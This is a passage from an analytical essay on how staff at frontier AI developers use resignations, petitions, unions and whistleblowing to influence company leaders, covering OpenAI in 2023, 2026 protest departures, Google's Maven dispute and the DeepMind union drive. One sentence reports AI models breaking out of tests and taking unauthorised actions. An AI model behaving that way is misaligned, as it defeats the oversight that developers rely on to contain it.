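| The directors believe the threat | Microsoft had promised jobs, and several senior people had already resigned |

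So many OpenAI employees signed the threat to resign that the directors had reason to take it seriously even if they doubted most of the signers. If only a third of the signers had left, the company would have lost almost a third of its staff within days.

Microsoft's offer did the most to make the threat credible. Employees who resign in protest normally lose their salary and colleagues, but these employees could move together to a company that had promised to match their pay. Nadella did not really want them to come, though. In testimony quoted by The American Bazaar, he said that a mass departure would have been "bad for OpenAI, and obviously bad for Microsoft", which stood to lose much of its investment.

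The offer also gave the directors less reason to hold out. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary, and the directors' duty was to its mission of developing AI safely. In principle, they could have accepted the collapse of the business if that served the mission. But the employees would have gone on building the same kind of system under Altman at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no control over them.

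The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees could not sell their shares on a stock market, so for many of them this was a rare chance to sell. They had good reason to fear that the sale would fail without Altman. It closed in early 2024, after he returned. Nobody knows how many employees signed because of the sale, but anyone who owned shares and cared only about their value would have signed.

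### Whom the threat served

The employees protected Altman from the board, which alone had the legal power to dismiss him. OpenAI had set up its nonprofit board so that investors' interests could not override the mission. But the staff shared the investors' interest in the company's survival, and together they overrode the board.

Microsoft gained some influence over who would replace the directors. Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. GeekWire reports that he objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, and that he suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. That may be true, but the board had just given in to its staff and its largest investor,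 and would have found it hard to ignore his views.

Wade and Bach concluded at the time that AI safety had lost, because the directors most worried about AI's dangers had gone and people who shared their worries would struggle to be heard. Some later events fit that view. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team he had helped to lead, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. But OpenAI's collapse would not necessarily have made anyone safer, since Microsoft would have taken over much of its work. The employees clearly weakened the check on Altman, but whether they also made a catastrophe more likely depends on how Microsoft would have behaved.

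Employees would find it harder to use the same threat to remove a leader. OpenAI's staff were trying to undo a four-day-old change, with senior executives on their side and an outside company offering to hire them all. A group that wanted its chief executive dismissed would probably have to organise while he still controlled pay, promotions and access to information, and his allies might also threaten to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face that risk too if they wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei, so their legal power may be of little use unless they first find out how the staff would react.

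### Resigning alone

Most employees who have left frontier developers in protest left one at a time. Their companies could continue operating without them, and few of these employees demanded anything that a leader could have granted to keep them.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter. He warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most." He planned to study poetry and become "invisible". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports no demand in the letter, and without one Anthropic's leaders had nothing to concede. Sharma may not have been seeking a concession. If he resigned only to stop taking part in the company's work, leaving achieved that.

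Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week over the company's decision to start putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in *The New York Times* that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", and that advertising would give OpenAI strong reasons to break its own rules on how it used what they had told ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig's objection was specific enough for OpenAI to act on, but it came after the company had committed to advertising, and her resignation did not stop the rollout. OpenAI almost certainly stood to lose less from one researcher's departure than from giving up advertising.

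Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week, which meant half of its founding team had gone. Both wrote friendly farewells, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Senior people leave AI companies for many reasons, so a count of resignations is a bad measure of protest.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both companies of racing to build AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's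 staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic then supported part of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people, act as people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Their support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled outlier, and neither had to resign to give it.

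Coxon asked other researchers to consider whether to "put your head down" or to "call for different conditions". He did not say what Anthropic could do to satisfy him. His post passed 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and led three US senators with very different views on AI to support the same bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, invited him to testify on 5 October at a hearing on a package of AI bills, where representatives of the large AI companies were also due to appear.

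Anthropic's leaders gave Coxon no obvious concession. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models broke out of tests and took unauthorised actions. But those pauses came before Coxon resigned, and after more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI research. On 28 August, OpenAI had started to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic listed its shares about ten weeks after Coxon left. He did influence politicians and the public, whose support might eventually matter more than one company's response, but a bill can have politicians' backing and still be far from passing.

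Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team less than two weeks before Coxon's announcement. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) makes much more definite demands. Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself. They should also report safety incidents and near misses under stricter rules, meet minimum standards for their safety plans and let independent assessors check that they do. Benton put these demands to the public rather than to Anthropic, and went to work for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems.

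In October 2026, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit OpenAI. During his three and a half years there, he had helped to draft the framework that the company uses to judge whether models are dangerous, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. According to Reuters' account, carried in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he objected to the company's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards once problems appeared. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, and more safety research before companies built more capable systems.

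OpenAI replied that it already paused training or held back models when necessary, and it announced no change in response. Robinson mainly criticized the company's culture, which is probably harder to change than a rule and certainly harder to check. OpenAI's leaders could have tried to satisfy him by hiring more safety experts or delaying the next launch, but neither would have shown that the culture had changed.

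### How scarce are the researchers?

An employee who resigns has more leverage if the company cannot find anyone as good. By August 2026, frontier developers were still competing hard for a small group of elite researchers. Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had left it for Anthropic. Meta had spent heavily on well-known recruits and then lost several of them, some to OpenAI. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports these moves, and also that departures interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and force companies to pay repeatedly for the same few people.

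Pay for top AI researchers has risen. Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google when he joined OpenAI in 2015. In 2025, Altman said that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive disputed this, saying that only a few senior recruits could receive that much and that it was not simply a signing bonus. Offers near that size are evidence that companies think the best researchers are very hard to replace, but they are much weaker evidence about the average engineer or policy specialist.

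A company can fill a vacancy more easily than the industry as a whole can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who would have stayed two more years resigns, and the company takes four months to find a replacement who does 90% as much work. The company loses those four months plus a tenth of the remaining 20, or six months' work, which is a quarter of what the researcher would have done. But if the replacement came from another developer, that developer now has a vacancy. Unless someone new enters the field, the industry loses the researcher's whole two years.

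When a researcher moves to a competitor, the old employer loses six months' work and the competitor gains an experienced researcher. The competitor's gain may worry the old employer's leader more than the lost work. The industry as a whole loses almost nothing. Researchers who want to change one company's behaviour can therefore threaten to join a rival, but those who want AI development to slow down have to leave frontier development altogether.

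Most researchers do not use their scarcity to slow AI development. According to Axios, they want money, computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to work in their own way. Weng was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors, the work that most alarmed Coxon and Benton. Leaders who compete for such people have a reason to offer them more computing power and more ambitious projects, so scarcity can push a company towards greater risk.

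### The hold of unvested shares

Much of a researcher's pay comes in shares that vest, meaning that the employee earns them in instalments over several years and forfeits the rest by leaving. Suppose a researcher receives a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years. Resigning after three years would mean giving up $1 million. If the share price had tripled by then, the final instalment would be worth $3 million, as much as the researcher would have forfeited by leaving after one year at the original price. A successful company can therefore keep experienced employees without granting them anything new.

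Vested shares can affect what people do after they leave a company, though they do not keep anyone in the job. A former employee with a very large stake has a large financial reason not to want the company harmed. Two years after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever still had a stake worth about $7 billion, and Musk's lawyers asked the judge to let them treat him as a hostile witness because of it. She refused, but gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him. Despite his stake, Sutskever gave evidence that damaged Altman.

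A stock market listing changes employees' financial incentives. While a company is private, employees can usually sell shares only when it arranges a sale, as OpenAI was doing in 2023. Once it is listed and any initial ban on insider sales has ended, they can sell vested shares whenever they like. Those who already have enough money then have less to lose by resigning. Axios reports that some researchers have sought jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI to get shares before a listing, and that Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the money. Such people seem unlikely to resign over safety while their shares are vesting, though they may leave for other reasons soon afterwards.

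### Should safety-minded employees leave?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible, put the case for leaving in October 2026. In Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. His argument has four premises:

1. The companies are taking a risk of catastrophe, and no level of that risk is acceptable.
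2. Safety work inside the companies is not slowing them enough, and it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship.
3. Neither the companies' leaders nor governments will change course in time.
4. Safety-minded researchers could do more good elsewhere, because organisations trying to build safer AI need people.

He concluded that anyone who truly puts safety first should leave. He also said he was not judging those who stay, and admitted that they have far more information and resources than the public.

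Many people who stay accept that the danger is serious. Given Hubinger's estimate, it would be very odd for him to stay at a company if he thought his work there made no difference. Coxon described colleagues who expected the race to happen whatever they did and had decided to make their part of it as safe as they could. They disagree with Bengio mainly about what happens after someone resigns.

Bengio is right that safety work can help a company sell its models, since a model that is less likely to deceive its users is a better product. But if the company would release the model anyway, the departure of safety researchers leaves the public with a more dangerous version. His argument depends on such departures delaying some launches or deterring some customers, and the resignations of 2026 provide little sign of either. A pretraining researcher like Coxon makes models more capable, and the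 industry has less of that work when he stops. Bengio's argument is therefore more convincing for pretraining researchers than for the safety researchers who might be most inclined to follow it.

Benton described a dilemma in which safety researchers believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The worry about replacements is reasonable. If only the people most concerned about safety leave, those who remain will on average care less about it, and the next letter to a board would need their signatures. But this argument is easy to overuse. The new employee might be just as careful, and in a field with so few experts, the company might find nobody suitable for months.

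The case for staying also depends on believing that one's own company is better than its rivals. Bengio rejects this because every American company says the same about itself, just as people in the United States say it about their country compared with China. His point should make employees suspicious of their own reasoning, but companies can differ in how carefully they work, and resigning from the most careful one might do harm by helping it to fall behind. Employees have difficulty judging whether their company is better, because their colleagues believe it too and they all own stock that depends on the company's success. Bengio says that his own motivated reasoning led him for years to believe what allowed him to continue the research he loved.

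Staying is useful only if leaders listen. Robinson had about as much inside influence as a safety employee could expect, and he still decided that OpenAI was not being careful enough. His experience is substantial evidence, but public accounts may understate how often staying works, because people who quietly persuade a chief executive to delay a model seldom write about it. Hubinger and Marks showed that employees can also warn the public while keeping their jobs and their access to information. They could do so because Anthropic tolerated it, and employees elsewhere may have less protection. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time Robinson's essay appeared, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

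A resignation can be better evidence of sincerity than a statement from a serving employee. Coxon gave up a well-paid job, which suggested that he meant what he said. Resigning is weaker evidence if the person has already become rich. After Robinson's essay, some readers argued that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Such disclosure is a fair test of sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether Robinson was right about OpenAI. People who have given up their unvested shares would probably benefit from saying so.

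Bengio's last premise is that these researchers would be more useful elsewhere. He founded one of the places they could go, LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that will not scheme against people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in where the researchers work, although LawZero has no shareholders who would profit. The premise is plausible for researchers who do not need a frontier developer's models or computing power, but weaker for those who study the newest models before release and would lose access to them. Benton's move to METR is a compromise, because outside evaluators can examine some of the companies' systems without depending on the companies for a salary.

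Neither those who urge employees to resign nor those who urge them to stay have shown that their advice is right for everyone. Capability researchers who think the race is reckless have a strong reason to resign, since the industry cannot quickly make up for their absence. For safety researchers, the choice depends on whether they can point to decisions they have changed. If they can't after several years, their case for staying rests mostly on the hope that they will have more influence later.

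Bengio's appeal asks people to leave, but it does not ask them to tell their employer first what would make them stay. The OpenAI threat worked by setting such a condition. If a researcher resigns outright, the company loses them whatever the leader does next, so the leader gains nothing by conceding. If two hundred researchers promised to resign on a certain date unless the company accepted outside inspections, the leader would have a reason to agree, and the researchers would keep their jobs and influence if the threat worked. They would need to find one another, agree on a demand and trust each other to go through with it. So far, no group at a frontier developer has made such a threat over safety.

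## Petitions, refusals to work and unions inside AI companies

Employees can also pressure a leader while keeping their jobs, by signing petitions, refusing particular tasks or joining a union. A petition does the company almost no immediate harm because the signers keep working. It has an effect only if it changes what the leader expects to happen next.

A petition with many signatures shows a company's leaders how many employees might refuse the work or leave. A complaint from three engineers may reflect an unusual view, but 3,000 signatures show that the view is common. Signers are also safer when more people sign. Suppose a company could dismiss ten people over a protest before its losses outweighed the benefit. The average signer's risk of dismissal would be 50% if 20 people signed and 1% if 1,000 did. The first signers have the least protection, so organisers often collect names privately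 until they have many, or let people sign anonymously.

A petition can also draw in other people who have leverage over the company. Reporters write about it, customers read the coverage, and legislators may ask the signers to testify.

People who refuse to do certain work put immediate pressure on an organisation, and they can lift it as soon as the organisation concedes. Belfield describes how 50 AI researchers pledged in April 2018 to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university. They feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The researchers risked little because KAIST did not employ them, whereas an employee who refuses an assignment may lose her job.

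### Five sources of bargaining power

Belfield takes five factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis to judge when employees are likely to win a dispute with their managers:

1. The company's products and services. A company whose products need constant maintenance cannot easily wait out a dispute, and one that sells to the public has more to fear from bad publicity than one with a few large clients.
2. The structure of bargaining, meaning the laws, contracts and organisations that shape how the two sides negotiate. Unions help employees, while confidentiality agreements help the company.
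3. The technology of production. Employees are stronger if their work requires rare skills and a skeleton crew could not keep the company running.
4. General economic conditions, above all whether there are more jobs than qualified people.
5. The employees' commitment to acting together.

In 2020 Belfield thought that every factor except the structure of bargaining favoured AI staff. As evidence of their commitment, Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

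### Google from 2018 to 2026

In March 2018, Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. In April they wrote an open letter against it, which gathered 3,000 signatures according to Belfield and 4,000 according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026). About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In October, it dropped out of the bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

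Google could concede without losing much revenue. Press reports at the time valued the Maven contract at about $9 million. Leaked emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year, but even that was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. The staff also made a specific demand, which Google could meet by letting the contract expire. And Google was competing with other companies for AI researchers, so it had good reason to fear losing more of them.

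After this victory, staff had to organise again in August 2018, when the press revealed Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Two employees who circulated a letter against it complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google eventually abandoned that project too, but its promises to staff were only company policy, which its leaders could change whenever they liked.

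Later protests were less successful. In April 2024, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The organisers said that Google dismissed about 50 people, including some who had not taken part. Google said that the protesters had disrupted work, which a petition does not do. Google could also dismiss everyone involved without much loss because so few people took part.

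In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, six years after he had advised researchers to express their views by choosing where to work. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work in April 2026. Staff at Google and OpenAI had also signed a joint letter about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Google still made a classified deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose".

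Belfield's factors explain part of the difference between 2018 and 2026:

| Factor | Google in 2018 | Google in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Mostly consumer products that advertising paid for | Consumer products and a much larger cloud business with corporate and government clients |
| Structure of bargaining | No recognised union | No recognised union, and staff remembered the 2024 dismissals |
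| Technology of production | Relied on skilled staff | Still relied on them, especially at DeepMind |
| Economic conditions | Rapid hiring | Many staff feared layoffs, though the best AI researchers remained scarce |
| Commitment | 3,000 to 4,000 signers | More than 600 signers, from a workforce about twice as large |

The factors leave out what Google stood to lose by giving in. By 2026, it could expect far more money from military AI than Maven had offered. The Pentagon had also punished Anthropic for insisting on limits, so Google's leaders had reason to worry about refusing the Pentagon. Even 4,000 signatures might not have been enough to make Google give in. But the 2026 signers had one advantage. Many of the employees who were hardest for Google to replace worked at DeepMind, and some of them had begun to organise a union.

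### A petition that the leaders signed

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest joint statement by staff of frontier developers, was published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." According to The Decoder, its central argument is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement made no demand of the staff's employers and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

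akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. Willison gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes estimates of what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, with workforce figures from LinkedIn:

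| Company | Signers in the saved list | Estimated share of staff that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The percentages are rough, especially for Google. Mowshowitz also noted that SpaceX's AI division was missing. Low percentages do not show that the other employees disagreed, since some may not have heard of the statement or may have disliked its wording.

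Some leaders signed it themselves, including Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the language and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

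OpenAI had already taken much the same position. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* covers an earlier post in which Altman and his chief scientist called for an international organisation that could help to slow frontier development when necessary. The petition therefore put little pressure on OpenAI's or Anthropic's leaders, who could sign it without giving up a product or delaying a model.

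The statement could still help employees put pressure on their leaders later. It let hundreds of people see which colleagues shared their worry, and an executive who has signed it will find it awkward to lobby against every practical way of slowing down. The leaders' support was not enough for Jacob Coxon, who signed about six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic in protest.

### Did researchers change OpenAI's politics?

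Employees have a stronger claim to have changed how OpenAI tries to influence governments. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman cancelled a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late in the process, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

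OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson said there was "a lot of debate" inside the company, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its technology and how quickly the technology was advancing. Other sources told Curi that executives had adapted to public hostility towards AI and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. If executives thought some regulation was inevitable, they had reason to support bills they could influence, whatever their staff thought.

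These explanations are compatible. Researchers who see a model behave dangerously can persuade their leaders that it is a problem, and the company can then truthfully say it responded to the technology. But the evidence that staff made the difference comes mainly from the staff themselves, who have reason to exaggerate their role. A source close to the Trump administration gave their account some support by complaining that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

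Staff pressure probably had the most effect on Brockman's donation. Researchers had objected to that payment, and he could satisfy them by not making it. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain the best researchers. If Brockman agreed, the donation was hardly worth the risk of losing any of them. It is harder to tell how much staff pressure affected OpenAI's support for the bills, because the company also had political and commercial reasons to support them.

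### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are seeking union recognition, which would be more lasting than a petition. An employer that recognises a union must negotiate with it over at least some working conditions. In Britain, a union can ask an employer to recognise it voluntarily. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can order recognition if the staff support it.

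Two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union, had already tried to win recognition at Google's wider UK business, which employs about 7,000 people. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns a joint application they made over Google UK Limited. In May 2026, Google said that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

Concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza was a large part of the motivation for the DeepMind union drive, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) also cites Google's decision to abandon its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The organisers told Steinhorn that they were inspired by Serbia's student movement, which avoids having identifiable leaders. An employer cannot easily weaken such a group by dismissing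 or promoting one person.

The drive went through these steps:

1. In early May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. Many headlines said that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise, but only people who already belonged to the union took part. Press reports from spring 2025 had put the number seeking to join at about 300.
2. The unions then wrote to management. According to Computer Weekly, they gave it ten working days to recognise them or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks.
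3. On 19 May, DeepMind's leaders refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, before the unions could turn to the committee.
4. In November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee.
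5. On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that a ballot was still to come.

The employees have asked for a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and for an independent ethics body. According to The Next Web, they also want Google to restore its weapons pledge and end military uses of its AI. A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork said they also want assurances about redundancies caused by automation. Fortune reported plans for "research strikes". Such a strike would probably hurt Google only if it lasted long enough to delay the next model.

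Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. In May, the Communication Workers Union put the number at more than 1,000 and Fortune at around 1,000, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 in December. The company may have hired more people, or the two sides may have changed which jobs they counted. The jobs included in this group, known as the bargaining unit, determine who can vote.

Employers and unions often disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit. The same branch of the Communication Workers Union also represents UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes a dispute there over whether the unit should include managers. The dispute went to a hearing before the committee in October, with a decision due several weeks later. An employer can dispute the unit's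 scope to delay a ballot, or try to win the ballot by including people who are likely to vote no.

A change in the law in April 2026 made the DeepMind ballot easier to win. Before then, the union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the bargaining unit. Now it needs only the majority. In a unit of 1,200 people, the old rule required at least 480 votes in favour. Under the new rule, 301 would be enough if half the unit voted. The organisers hope for a higher turnout, because a union backed by only a quarter of the staff could not threaten a very damaging strike.

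Another new rule gives unions a right to enter workplaces. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including those at King's Cross in London. Easier access does not guarantee that a union will win recognition, though. In November, staff at the video game developer Rockstar rejected a union recognition deal, according to *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* (Kerr, 2026).

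### What the law lets a union negotiate

Winning the ballot would not give DeepMind's staff a right to negotiate over military contracts. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The employer can agree to bargain over other subjects, but the committee cannot force it to. Even the unions' *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from their wider campaign, lists only those three subjects.

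Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind is relying on this limit, arguing that staff can negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts it signs or which technologies they build. The company is probably right about what the law requires. Recognition would still give staff a regular meeting with management, and they could offer to be flexible over pay in return for a right to refuse military projects.

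Under British law, an agreement between a union and an employer is not legally binding unless it includes a written statement that it is. But its terms can become part of each employee's contract, which a court will enforce. A right to refuse certain projects would fit into an individual contract quite easily, but a promise to set up an ethics body would fit much less well, so Google's leaders might be able to drop that promise as they dropped the weapons pledge.

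A lawful strike in Britain requires a ballot and a dispute that mainly concerns matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or how the employer allocates work. DeepMind's researchers could plausibly hold a lawful strike over whether Google may order them to build military systems. A strike to stop Google from selling existing systems to the Pentagon would look more like a political protest, and a court might order the union to call it off.

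American law matters more for OpenAI and Anthropic, since most of their staff work in the United States. US employers must bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The Supreme Court has excluded many decisions about the basic direction of the business from this duty, although the employer may have to negotiate over their effects on staff. If OpenAI decided to automate its research, a union there could therefore insist on discussing severance pay. The union could also raise the decision itself, but OpenAI could probably refuse to discuss it.

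The two countries also differ on who can take part. Britain's recognition rules cover "workers", who include some contractors as well as employees. American law excludes independent contractors, supervisors and managers who set company policy. Most researchers and engineers would probably qualify, but a senior scientist who directs a team or decides which models the company trains might not. An American union could therefore lack some of the people whose departure would hurt the company most.

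US law also protects employees who act together without a union, as long as they are protesting their own working conditions. They can generally walk out together over these conditions, although the company may hire permanent replacements if the dispute is over pay or similar terms. They usually have no protection if they stay at work and accept their pay but refuse certain tasks. Researchers who kept working on medical AI but refused a military assignment could therefore be in a weaker legal position than those who stopped work altogether.

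### Would unions make AI companies more careful?

One argument for unionising is that it addresses the weaknesses of petitions. Google's staff won a promise in 2018 but had no way to enforce it in 2025. A union can get a promise written into a contract, pay for lawyers and keep its members organised between disputes. Sofia Liguori worked on the union drive as a DeepMind researcher, then resigned and publicised the company's lifelong non-disparagement clause. She told Steinhorn that AI companies could not afford strikes. Organisers also want to act before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

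A union would also make it easier for staff to issue a conditional threat like the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023. It would already have its members' names and a procedure for voting, so organizers wouldn't have to find hundreds of willing colleagues in a weekend. But staff could also use the union to defend a popular leader against the board.

Critics can object that unions care more about pay and job security than about safety, and Google's history gives them some support. In November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over how the company handled sexual harassment, several times as many as had signed the Maven letter. TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 4,500 Google employees petitioned for job security, asking the company to offer voluntary departures before layoffs and to guarantee severance pay. That was about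 seven times the number who had signed the April letter against military work.

A union has to represent all these people, and many employees of frontier developers own shares whose value might fall if the company delayed a model, so a majority could easily vote for faster releases. The law also favours financial concerns, since it gives unions firmer rights over pay than over projects. The union drive at DeepMind is a partial counterexample because it began over weapons and surveillance, but its organisers have focused on how governments use AI and much less on whether AI might escape human control. One organiser told Steinhorn that Americans seemed more worried about losing control of AI, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement of their own.

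Employers might also respond by screening out applicants who seem likely to join a union. British and American law both forbid companies to reject people for belonging to one, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that this was the reason after a series of interviews about "culture" and "mission". If the people most worried about safety were also the most likely to organise, this screening would exclude many of them, and the remaining staff would be less likely to object to a dangerous release, with or without a union.

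While top researchers are scarce, a company that screened them could lose excellent candidates to competitors. Screening applicants for junior posts would be less risky, because there are more of them, and harder for outsiders to notice. Companies already have an incentive to prefer applicants who share their leaders' views, and a union would strengthen it.

The objection about pay applies mainly to the hope that a union would slow AI development, because slower development could cost members money. It applies less to DeepMind employees' demand for a right of moral refusal, because colleagues who do not share an objector's views can support that right without giving up much. Google could still assign the work to someone else, so the right would constrain its leaders only if enough people with the necessary skills refused.

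## Whistleblowing, gag clauses and dismissals

Employees can put pressure on a leader by telling other people what they know, as well as by striking or resigning. Customers will not cancel over a danger they do not know about, directors cannot question a chief executive about a test result they have not seen, and governments struggle to regulate risks they learn about only after an accident. Staff at frontier developers often see these risks first, because they work with new models before anyone outside can use them.

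A single engineer with a convincing document might hurt a company as much as a hundred engineers who resign together, and she doesn't need to organise anyone. But she can use the document only once, and if she offers to keep quiet in return for a concession, she risks being accused of blackmail. Whistleblowers therefore seldom bargain, and instead disclose what they know in the hope that customers, directors or officials will use their own leverage.

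Whom employees tell about a problem affects what they can achieve and what they risk. They can report it internally to a manager, a safety team or the board, as Ilya Sutskever did when he gave other OpenAI directors his evidence against Sam Altman. The company can then fix the problem without exposing its secrets, but it can also ignore the report. If employees make a protected disclosure to an authority, such as an attorney general, the law forbids their employer from punishing them for it.

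An employee who speaks to the press usually has much less legal protection, even if she reveals no secrets and says only that her employer is reckless. A leaker passes on confidential material without permission, usually anonymously. In 2022, The Intercept obtained leaked training materials about Google's cloud contract with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the materials showed Israel's defence ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. The leak gave outsiders some means of judging Google's claim that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military work.

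### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days stood to lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

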